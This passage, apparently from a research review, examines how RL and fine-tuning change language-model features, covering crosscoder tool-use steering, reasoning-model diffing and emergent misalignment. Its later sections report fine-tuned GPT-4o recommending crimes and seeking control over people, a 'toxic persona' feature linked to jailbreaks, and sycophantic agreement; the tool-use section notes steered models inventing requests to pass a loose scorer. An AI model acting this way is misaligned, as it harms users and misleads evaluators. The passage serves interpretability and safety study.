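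The ± figures are standard deviations across crosscoders. The gains ranged from 7 to 64 points for the RL model and from 0 to 20 for the base model. All 48 crosscoders improved the RL model, but they shared the same two models, training text and test prompts, so their results are not 48 independent confirmations.

The gain is odd because reconstruction loses information, which would normally make a model worse. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the most active features filters out noise while preserving the information needed for tool calling. They found almost no correlation between a crosscoder's reconstruction error and the RL model's gain (r = 0.08). That fits their suggestion, but it also fits explanations in which the gain has little to do with better tool use.

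One such explanation is the scoring. An answer counted as correct if the tool it called roughly matched any tool listed in the prompt, even if that tool didn't suit the request. However, half of the ToolRL training examples came from a dataset that teaches a model when to call a tool and when to answer directly. Qian and colleagues also praised a 3-billion-parameter model for asking which film the user wanted to see before buying a ticket, an answer that would have failed under this scoring.

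In one example from the tool-use study, the prompt lists seven functions for handling lists and strings and, as displayed, contains no user request. The RL model asks what the user would like to do, which is scored as a failure. After steering, it invents a request to split a list into chunks of two and calls the list-splitting function, which is scored as a pass. A higher score can therefore mean that a model has become more likely to call tools, even when it shouldn't.

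The starting score of 19% is also surprisingly low. In Qian and colleagues' tests, their 3-billion-parameter model got about 82% of the calls right in one category of a standard benchmark. Shportko and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, which may have cut some off before the model finished reasoning and made the call. If so, an intervention could raise the score just by shortening the model's reasoning.

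The training text may also have contributed, because half of the crosscoders' text samples were tool-use conversations. According to the model card for one of the 48 crosscoders, *cc-D8k-nol1-k45*, each sample supplied only the activation at its last token. A dictionary fitted to so many tool-use activations could bias its reconstructions towards them. Training a crosscoder on web text alone would test this.

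Even with the spillover, the base model only named suitable tools in ordinary prose and never wrote a properly formatted tool call with any of the 48 crosscoders. Shportko and colleagues think that information about tool use leaked during training into the decoders of features shared between the models. But a crosscoder's encoder reads both models, and the model card's example code gives it both models' activations. If the evaluation did the same, the RL model's activations helped produce the base model's while it answered, so some transfer would be unsurprising. A crosscoder trained on two copies of the base model would show how much of the 6.8 points depends on the RL model.

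Shportko and colleagues also asked whether the reserved features contain the whole effect of RL. When they penalised activity in those features, the RL model's average gain fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points with 5% of the dictionary reserved, and from 35.2 to 32.0 with 10%. They conclude that the reserved part concentrates the difference between the models but does not contain all of it. The 10% result is weak evidence for this, because the penalty raised the gain in three of the six matched comparisons and lowered it in three, and one large drop, from 64 to 25, accounts for the lower average. The ordinary crosscoders support the conclusion better, since they had no reserved features and improved the RL model about as much (32.9 points, against 30.5).

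### Is it a single feature?

To choose features for steering, Shportko and colleagues ranked the RL model's reserved features by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text. They kept those active on at least 30% of the tool-use samples and at most 10% of the general ones. Seven features remained in the crosscoder for the main test. This procedure finds features that detect tool-use text, but the base model may detect it too, and the ranking doesn't compare the two models.

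They then steered the RL model by adding more of a feature to its activations:

x′ = x + (α − 1)·f·d

where f is the feature's activation, d is its direction and α sets the strength. At α = 32, they added 31 times the feature's usual contribution. Amplifying one feature this way raised tool correctness by 65 points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.9 to 82.1. The table gives the best gain, in percentage points, for different numbers of amplified features.

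| Features amplified | RL model's reserved features | Features shared between models | Ordinary crosscoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +65.0 | +32.5 | +47.5 |
| 2 | +65.0 | +17.5 | +57.5 |
| 3 | +62.5 | +40.0 | +30.0 |
| 4 | +57.5 | +37.5 | +37.5 |
| 5 | +47.5 | +47.5 | +57.5 |
| 33 | not tested | not tested | +70.0 |
| 38 | not tested | +62.5 | not tested |

The table supports the claim that one feature is enough to change behaviour. At seven of the nine layers tested, a single reserved feature raised the score by at least 35 points. But the table doesn't show that the effect of RL is located in one feature, because there are evidently many ways to make this model call tools. Amplifying a single feature of the ordinary crosscoder raised the score by 47.5 points, and its confidence interval (27.0 to 68.0) overlaps heavily with that of the reserved feature. Larger sets of features shared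 between the models raised the score almost as much.

The figures are also noisy. In the ordinary crosscoder, the gain fell from 57.5 to 30.0 points when the number of features rose from two to three, then returned to 57.5 with five. Each figure is the best result from several steering strengths tested on the same prompts, and this selection exaggerates it. If six settings all had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the best would on average look about ten points better than it was. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't repeated the best results on new prompts.

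The feature mostly detects the ToolRL template. It is active on the markers around tool calls and replies, and on standard text about parameters. Qian and colleagues rewarded those markers directly, so RL may well have strengthened the feature. Narrow fine-tuning can also bias a model's activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such biases even on the first few tokens of random text, and could use them to work out what the training had been about. If ToolRL left such a bias, a crosscoder might represent it as a feature of the RL model, and amplifying it could produce tool calls without revealing what normally leads the model to make one.

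A matched control would help separate these possibilities. Shportko and colleagues steered the RL model with the base model's reserved features and found no effect, but those features' decoder vectors are zero in the RL model, so no other result was possible. They describe this as a check on their code. They don't report amplifying random reserved features by a similar amount, or removing the chosen feature to see whether tool calls become rarer.

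It is also unclear how much of the gain came from steering. The paper's formula adds the feature to the model's original activations, but its worked example uses reconstructed activations for the answers both before and after steering. Reconstruction with this crosscoder raised the score by 38 points without any steering.

The abstract on the conference site says that the features "causally mediate" tool calling, but the full paper omits "causally". Its limitations section says that the interventions change how readily the model emits tool calls, and that the base model may already have the underlying ability. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than it supports the title's.

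### Mathematics: stable features with no detectable effect

Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics using GRPO and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They selected features by a score called ν, which is high when a feature belongs mainly to one of the two models. The high-ν features recurred when they retrained the crosscoder with different random seeds, even after a check designed to exclude matches based only on particular words.

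They then ablated the features on 100 problems and ablated random features of matched magnitude on the same problems. They detected no difference between the two ablations' effects on the task. Using the same problems for both makes the comparison more sensitive because differences in difficulty cancel out.

With 100 problems, the test could still have missed a modest effect. If the two ablations led to different results on 20 problems, the high-ν ablation would have to do worse on at least 15 of them, a net loss of at least ten correct answers, for the difference to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test could also have missed a real contribution if other parts of the model took over, as happened when Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked 122 attention heads. The features may therefore still be useful, but nobody has shown what they contribute.

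Fujisawa and Kondo ran two controls that help explain what the selection picked up. Both controls used the base model on both sides of the crosscoder, so training could not have caused any difference. When the two sides received exactly the same activations, none of the 12 crosscoders produced a high-ν feature, which is the correct result.

For the other control, they split the data in half and gave one half to each side. The crosscoder had to describe activations from unrelated pieces of text as if they came from the same token. This produced 50 to 200 times as many high-ν features as the real comparison of the base and RL models, and they were about as stable across seeds.

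This probably happens because the two sides read different text. Suppose one side reads a sentence about cooking while the other reads a line of Python. A cooking feature helps reconstruct only the first activation, so a longer decoder vector for the other side would do little to reduce the error. The feature then looks specific to one model even though the models are identical. It can recur with every seed because the data mismatch is the same each time.

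Fujisawa and Kondo conclude that the score responds to any systematic difference between the two sides. In the real comparison, where both models read the same text, the high-ν features may reflect a general drift in activations after RL. Such drift is a real effect of training, unlike an L1 crosscoder's artefacts, but it may have nothing to do with how the model solves problems, even if it recurs under every seed.

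### Features that recur, and features that matter

Others have also found that features can recur without explaining much. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, sparse dictionaries trained to imitate one of a network's processing blocks. Most of the features that recurred across seeds in Gemma 3 4B were single neurons of the original network. A dictionary with a million features contained only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 neurons the researchers counted in the original block. The recurring features were therefore mostly parts of the network that were already visible without the dictionary.

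*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a sharper mismatch between feature directions and their roles, in copies of a small transformer trained from different seeds. At the later layers, at least 98% of SAE features had a counterpart in another copy with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But the effects of components in one copy only moderately predicted those in another, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7.

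*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which features seem important but don't recur. It examines the enormous values that language models produce in a few dimensions and at a few tokens. These values help attention heads focus on particular tokens, but they also dominate the statistics. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activations lay along a single direction.

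A dictionary can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is horizontal and an activation lies 100 units along it. One horizontal feature can rebuild the activation at strength 100. Two features pointing 60 degrees above and below the horizontal, each at strength 100, can rebuild it equally well, because each contributes 50 units horizontally and their vertical parts, of about 87 units, cancel. A rule that limits only the number of active features does not favor the single feature if both solutions fit within the limit, so different seeds may produce different combinations.

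Ablating one feature of the pair leaves the other's 87 vertical units uncancelled, which makes the model's predictions much worse. The feature therefore seems very important even though it represents nothing by itself. In five strongly affected models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features. An L1 penalty discourages such combinations because it increases with total strength, which is 200 for the pair and 100 for the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to GPT-2's SAE, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The L1 penalty therefore protects against this artefact, although it creates false model-specific features in crosscoders.

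Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back after reconstruction. They also tested this on crosscoders, using four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. When the two sets in a pair were identical, only 2.7% of the 50 features that contributed most to reconstruction recurred across seeds, but 91.3% did once the dominant direction was removed. When the pair came from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and the final checkpoint, the figures were 2.7% and 93.0%. Removing a random direction didn't help. The share of the whole dictionary that recurred hardly changed, so an average over all features would not reveal the problem.

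In the same experiments, the count of new or lost features varied widely with how the crosscoder enforced sparsity. With an L1 penalty like that of Lindsey and colleagues, 13.43% of the crosscoder's features belonged only to the halfway checkpoint at the weakest penalty, but 0.15% and 0.10% did at two stronger ones. Crosscoders that limited the number of active features had none.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction held 99.9% of the variation. SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of what lay outside that direction. A similar imbalance could help explain why reconstruction error was such a poor guide to behaviour in the tool-use study by Shportko and colleagues, which also limited the number of active features and used a smaller model from the same family. However, they normalised their activations, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in their crosscoders.

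### What would show that the features are causes

The two studies can both be right about what they measured. Amplifying a feature tests whether it can produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the model normally depends on it. A template detector could trigger tool calls when amplified to 32 times its usual strength, yet make little difference when removed. Mathematics features that fail the removal test might still change the answers if amplified. Researchers who claim that features cause a trained skill should therefore report both tests, on problems they did not use to choose the features or the steering strength.

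It also needs random features for comparison, matched in a way that suits the intervention. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compared two kinds of intervention on 24 inputs involving gender. The gap between them was 0.085 when they were matched on total size, 0.047 when matched on their effect on the model's whole output, and 0.012 when matched on size token by token. The sample is small, but the sevenfold range is a good reason to state exactly what "matched" means.

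The comparison should start from the checkpoint immediately before RL, which for ToolRL is the instruction-tuned model. A control run with shuffled labels, in which rewards no longer depend on the right answers, can show which features change without a useful training signal. The release accompanying *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes such a run. If a feature grows as much there as in ordinary RL, its growth is probably a side effect of training. Repeating the RL itself with several seeds, as Chen and colleagues did, would show whether the change is typical.

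Even with these controls, neither study could show whether RL's features are shared across tasks, because each tested only one skill. Shportko and colleagues' feature responds to ToolRL's markers and might never activate on an ordinary mathematics problem.

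## Reasoning models: new features, or old features used at new times

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models split problems into parts, check their results, and backtrack (drop one approach and try another). Base models do this much less. Reasoning training may have created new features for these behaviours, or it may have changed when the model uses features it already had from pretraining.

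The difference matters for any feature shared across tasks. Suppose a feature for mistakes is active on code, mathematics and conversation after RL. If it was just as active on all three in the base model, the sharing came from pretraining and is poor evidence about what RL built. If it was active only on mathematics in the base model, RL extended it to the other two. A researcher who looks only at the finished model can't tell which happened.

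Much of the evidence also comes from models that never went through RL for reasoning. Developers made them by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning to imitate reasoning text from a stronger model that had been through RL, often DeepSeek-R1.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models and a few added parts. If a base model already has the skills it needs, adding a signal for when to use each one should recover most of the reasoning model's accuracy.

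They began by sorting each reasoning model's behaviour into categories. They collected its answers to about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then fitted an SAE with 5 to 15 features, at most three of which could be active on a sentence. Another language model read the sentences that activated each feature and named what they had in common. The names include "Problem Decomposition", "Answer Declarations" and, for one small model, "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

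When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of these SAEs with five random seeds, 93% of its features matched between runs, far more than Paulo and Belrose found for large SAEs. However, Venhoff and colleagues also report that directions within a dictionary had cosine similarities close to 1. If that is true of this SAE, almost any pair of features would have passed their matching threshold of 0.7. A check by a human annotator is more reassuring. Seeing only example sentences, the annotator gave 8 of the 15 categories the same meaning as the language model had, and 6 a partly similar one.

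Next, the researchers had the base model read the reasoning model's solutions and marked every token where the two models disagreed about what should come next. The SAE assigned each of these points to a category. For each category c, they trained a steering vector v_c that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's choice:

x′ = x + α·v_c

Here x is the base model's activation, and a small additional network sets the strength α at each token.

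Finally, they built a hybrid. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. If both prefer the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. The measure of success is

recovered share = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

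For example, Qwen2.5-32B got 61.1% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Its RL-trained version got 95.8% and the hybrid got 81.8%, so the hybrid recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points, or about 60%. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered for all nine pairs. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the last column uses another 1,000 competition problems. The ORZ models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which applies RL directly to base models.

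| Reasoning model | Base model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
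| R1-Distill-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | distilled, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The four RL-trained pairs average 76%. The paper gives about 11% for distillation, but the four distilled pairs average only 8.5%, and including QwQ raises the average to 11%. The cleanest comparison is among the three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. All three scored between 95% and 99% on MATH500, but the hybrid gained 20.7 points with the RL-trained model's signals and 5.4 points with signals from either of the other two.

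Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. This fits with *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, which reports few model-specific features after RL. In two of the RL pairs, Venhoff and colleagues also tested which parts of the hybrid mattered. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing categories at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. These good controls show that the vectors do more than make the base model abandon its first answer.

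It is less clear that the reasoning model supplies only timing. The hybrid steers exactly where the two models disagree, and in some of those places the base model is about to make an error. If the base model is about to write 8 × 3 = 25 and the reasoning model prefers 24, the disagreement triggers a vector just before the mistake, so it provides information about the error as well as when to calculate. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one, but this can't separate the two effects because it would have removed both kinds of information. A classifier that decided when to steer from the base model's activations alone would help separate them.

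Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only the question. Venhoff and colleagues did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. But simply asking for step-by-step work might have closed some of the same gap, and they don't report that comparison.

For the larger RL models, about half of the improvement on competition problems remains unexplained. The base model may lack some of the necessary abilities, or steering with a handful of fixed vectors may be too crude to bring them out. The researchers acknowledge the same uncertainty about the distilled models. Those models' categories also often concern style. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 was towards restating the problem and 17% was towards remarks about the model's own thinking.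 Steering a base model to restate a question may do little to improve its accuracy, whether or not the behaviour is new to it.

If RL mostly changes when a model uses each behaviour, a unified objective might lie in the rule that decides this. Comparisons of individual features could easily miss such a rule, and Venhoff and colleagues developed their method partly because they expected it to be hard to break into features. But they tested the hybrids only on mathematics, and they describe their categories as biased towards it. It is not yet known whether one rule governs many kinds of task.

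### An old direction with a new effect

A feature can also stay in the same place in the model but gain a new effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B and its version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model often backtracks, typically with the word "Wait".

Ward and colleagues ran the distilled model's reasoning through both models. In each model, they took the average activation 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. The resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Steering the distilled model with the base model's direction made it backtrack about as much as steering with its own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

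The direction also did little to raise the probability of "wait" and "but" directly, so it seems to represent something more abstract. The base model apparently computes this already, and fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. Because both models use similar directions on the same text, a crosscoder would probably classify the direction as shared and miss the change in its effect.

This direction only partly explains backtracking. It is present on much of the text, including many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals, and they present the result mainly to show that such reuse can happen. They studied one distilled model, so we don't yet know whether RL changes base models in the same way.

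Baek and Tegmark interpret similar evidence differently. Their crosscoder on a distilled Qwen model found some base-model features that were active on reasoning text, but steering the base model with them didn't make it correct itself more. They conclude that these features probably just detect the word "wait". But in Llama, at least, a direction that didn't change the base model's behavior still changed the distilled model's. Steering both models, as Ward and colleagues did, is therefore a better test of where a feature came from than steering the base model alone.

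Both findings could be true of the same model. Distillation might add a new feature that triggers backtracking but is activated by a direction the base model already had. A count of model-specific features would include the new feature but not the direction that activates it.

### Learning only the difference

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for changes in computation instead of changes in activations. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. A transcoder adapter is a sparse dictionary T that learns only what fine-tuning added to it:

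MLP_tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

An SAE has to represent everything in the activations, most of which training may not have changed. An adapter's features represent only the change, so many fewer need to be active at once. In the adapter that the researchers studied most closely, an average of 1.4 of each layer's 8,192 features were active on a token.

The two models compared were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek produced the second by fine-tuning the first on 800,000 examples from R1, without RL, so the results show what changes when a model is trained to imitate a reasoning model.

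To test the adapters, Hu and colleagues kept the distilled model's attention heads and embeddings, restored the base model's MLPs, and added the adapters. The resulting model wrote reasoning as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the gain in accuracy. Without the adapters, it showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes to the attention heads weren't enough on their own, though they may still be necessary because every version that reasoned had them.

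A language model then sorted 7,000 of the adapters' features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation or common words. Another 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 8.6% were plainly about reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms.

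The count is weak evidence for that, because a few features can have a large effect. Their own study of hesitation shows this. They selected 4,812 features that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 active only at fixed positions in the prompt's template. Together these are 2.4% of all the adapters' features. Removing them cut "wait" tokens from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand, and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens.

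Accuracy fell on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of 30 competition problems, where it dropped from 26% to 20%, or about two problems. The researchers also added the features to the version without adapters, whose output almost never showed hesitation. Adding the template features alone produced 0.2 "wait" tokens per thousand, adding the hesitation features alone produced 1.5, and adding both produced 8.2. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

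In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced which features had contributed to that word. They found the hesitation and template features, along with input from the base model's own representations, which supports Ward and colleagues' account. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70, and no adapter feature that checked the answer or expressed doubt. (The base model's MLPs could still have done some checking, because the tracing treats them as background.)

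These features show that counting features shared across tasks can mislead a search for objectives. They are active whatever the subject, like the template features that chat tuning added to Gemma, and they also affect behaviour by helping to make the model hesitate. They would therefore pass a test based on activity and perhaps one based on ablation, even though they reflect a habit of writing "wait" rather than an objective.

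It is also unclear whether the adapters' features are new in the sense that matters here. Each one describes computation that the base model's MLP didn't perform, but it may be responding to something the base model already represented. Hu and colleagues make the same point. The adapters show where distillation changed the model's response to a representation, but not whether distillation created that representation.

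### Do the same features stay active after RL?

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced an RL training method that uses SAE features to assign credit to individual tokens in an answer. Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. SAEPO adds a bonus to tokens whose features resemble those in correct answers to the same question, and a penalty to tokens whose features resemble those in wrong ones.

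The SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base has 65,536 features. The researchers fitted it to web text before RL and then froze it. For RL, they used both GRPO and GSPO, a variant that compares the new and old models over whole answers instead of single tokens. To test whether the SAE still suited the model after RL, they ran the same math and code solutions through the base and trained models. They then counted how many of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 after RL.

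| Task | RL algorithm | Top 1,000 features kept | Reconstruction similarity before RL | Reconstruction similarity after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | GRPO | 94.3% | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| Mathematics | GSPO | 94.8% | 0.957 | 0.940 |
| Code | GRPO | 96.6% | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| Code | GSPO | 97.1% | 0.952 | 0.949 |

The policies therefore kept 94.3% to 97.1% of the base model's most active features. This is some evidence that RL left the common features in place, as expected. It is weaker evidence about which features RL strengthened. A feature active on 2% of tokens before RL and 6% afterwards could still count as kept. Rarely active reasoning features might never reach the top 1,000, which is only 1.5% of the dictionary.

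Using identical text also hides part of what Venhoff and colleagues call "learning when". If RL makes a model check its work more often, its own solutions will contain more checking, and its features for checking will be active more often. This difference doesn't appear when the models read the same prewritten solutions. The measurement is still useful because it isolates changes in how the model represents a given text, but it should be paired with a measurement on text that each model writes itself.

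Like any frozen dictionary, this one has no entry for a wholly new feature, which would end up in the reconstruction error or make some old features look a little stronger. RL could therefore have added something new even if the overlap were 100%.

The reconstruction error grew after RL. If the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction is s, the share of the activation's squared length that lies outside the reconstruction's direction is 1 − s². This share rises from about 8.4% to 13.1% for mathematics with GRPO, an increase of more than half, but only from 9.4% to 9.9% for code with GSPO. These figures are rough because they use average similarities. New features could account for some of the growth, but so could small rotations of old features or a change in background activity unrelated to the task. Fitting another dictionary to the errors before and after RL would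 help distinguish these explanations.

The figures also come only from policies that Zhao and colleagues trained with the SAE's help. They didn't report the overlap for ordinary GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. Their bonus tended to favour subject terms such as "volume" and "radius" and to penalise punctuation and connecting words. In Du and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs, by contrast, the features that strengthened mostly concerned formatting, while those that weakened mostly concerned the content of the problem. SAEPO's policies may therefore have kept different features from those that plain RL would keep.

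More interestingly, the frozen dictionary already carried some information about right and wrong steps. Such findings need careful interpretation. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looked for features that separate high-reward from low-reward reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they mostly track whether the solution is finished. In that study, 99% of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

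Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by editing only one step of each solution. When they introduced an error into 304 of the base model's solutions, for instance by changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, the score of the edited tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations on average. When they corrected an error in 120 others, it rose by 0.16. Since both the model and the dictionary predate RL, RL can't have created this information. But the experiment doesn't show that the base model has a general feature for mistakes. The score measures resemblance to other solutions, so a correct 24 might score high only because most of the correct solutions also contain a 24.

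### Giving new features a chance to appear

Du and colleagues fitted a pooled dictionary to the base model and every RL checkpoint, which avoids the main limitation of a frozen one. A feature that exists only after RL can get its own entry, and its activity in the base model should then be close to zero. They mostly found that existing features gradually strengthened, and they estimate that steering the base model with these features recovers around 80% of RL's gain, most of it from better formatting. However, they describe fitting the dictionary to activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so a feature that RL created for use halfway through a solution would have had little chance of getting an entry.

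The release *OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)* can also reveal new features, since its crosscoder reads the model both before and after the RL step. Its comparison of the RL step with post-training as a whole suggests that RL's changes are more concentrated in reasoning features than those of the earlier stages. But the correlation between how much RL changed a feature and how selective the feature is for reasoning is only +0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The source is a short model card that covers one layer of one small model and reports no controls or repeated runs. It also doesn't report whether the features that RL changed most were already reasoning features before RL.

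Training can also bring out existing features in areas other than reasoning, and the persona features linked to harmful behaviour seem to be an example. Zhao and colleagues' models would suit a first test of whether RL makes tasks share more features, because the mathematics and code runs started from the same base model and were analysed with the same dictionary. With GRPO, 57 features entered the top 1,000 after training on mathematics and 34 after training on code. If many of the same features entered both times, and more than entered after a control run with random rewards, that would be evidence that RL had increased sharing.

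## Rewarding wrong answers and cheating: features closest to motives

Most features in the comparisons above concern skills, formats or habits, such as writing "wait". When researchers train a model to give bad answers, the features that change look more like character traits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

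Training the model on one narrow task had changed its behaviour on many unrelated subjects. A new goal could explain this, but so could a change only in the character the model plays in conversation.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They had the model write questions and answers on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They then fine-tuned separate copies on correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. To measure misalignment, they gave each copy 44 prompts unrelated to its training and counted the replies that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while the correct answers did not. For example,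 when a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

To see what had changed, they fitted an SAE with 2.1 million features to the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and then left it unchanged. They ran the 44 prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning, and computed for each feature

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

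They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then numbered the features by the size of the average increase, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest, and took the first 1,000 as candidates.

A large increase in a feature's activity doesn't show that the feature causes misalignment, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate. They took the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers and adjusted the steering strength for each, allowing at most 10% of the answers to become incoherent. The final list contains the ten features with the strongest effect. It includes none of the nine features whose activity rose more than that of feature #10, so the size of the increase was a poor guide to a feature's effect.

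Feature #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The feature is more active on a randomly chosen such jailbreak than on a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 96% of the time.

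Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined, and the size of its increase distinguished those models from the aligned ones without error.

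Another experiment suggests why training would strengthen this feature. The researchers used it to steer the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the model's error on bad advice by making the feature more active. Because the feature also affects many other behaviours, the model becomes malicious on subjects the training never covered.

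Like any frozen dictionary, this SAE could not reveal new features. The researchers chose it because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining, but they could not use it to test that expectation. The steering results show, however, that the toxic persona direction could already affect GPT-4o's behavior before the model was trained on bad advice.

### One persona or several?

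Six of the ten features concern sarcasm or related material such as satire, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. The ten features produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

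The toxic persona feature is still among the best examples of a feature shared across tasks, because it became more active after separate training runs on nine subjects. But the runs were less varied than the list of subjects suggests, because GPT-4o had written all the wrong answers, following similar instructions. When the training data instead contained wrong mathematics answers and vulnerable code written by people, the feature was not very active, and the models showed almost no misalignment while they remained coherent. Wang and colleagues stopped most of these runs after 5 to 15 steps, before the models became too incoherent, so longer training on human errors might have had a different effect. Still, the feature may respond to how a language model writes when told to be wrong, rather than to errors in general.

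OpenAI published two follow-ups in December 2025. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is normally at its most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and steering with it makes answers clear, neutral and practical. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Yet many of the features that restored good behaviour did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers suppressed them. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve both gaining a bad character and losing the usual one. (Some persona features also fell during Claude's post-training.)

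Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed the weak link between a feature's increase and its effect. For a given answer, they scored each feature roughly as

attribution = (how far the feature is above its usual activity) × (how much a small increase in it would raise the answer's log-probability)

They compared the scores for good and bad answers to the same prompt. In one model, trained on inaccurate health information, the bad answers were misaligned. In a second, the bad answers agreed with a user's beliefs when they shouldn't have. The top feature was the same in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than steering with any other feature they tested.

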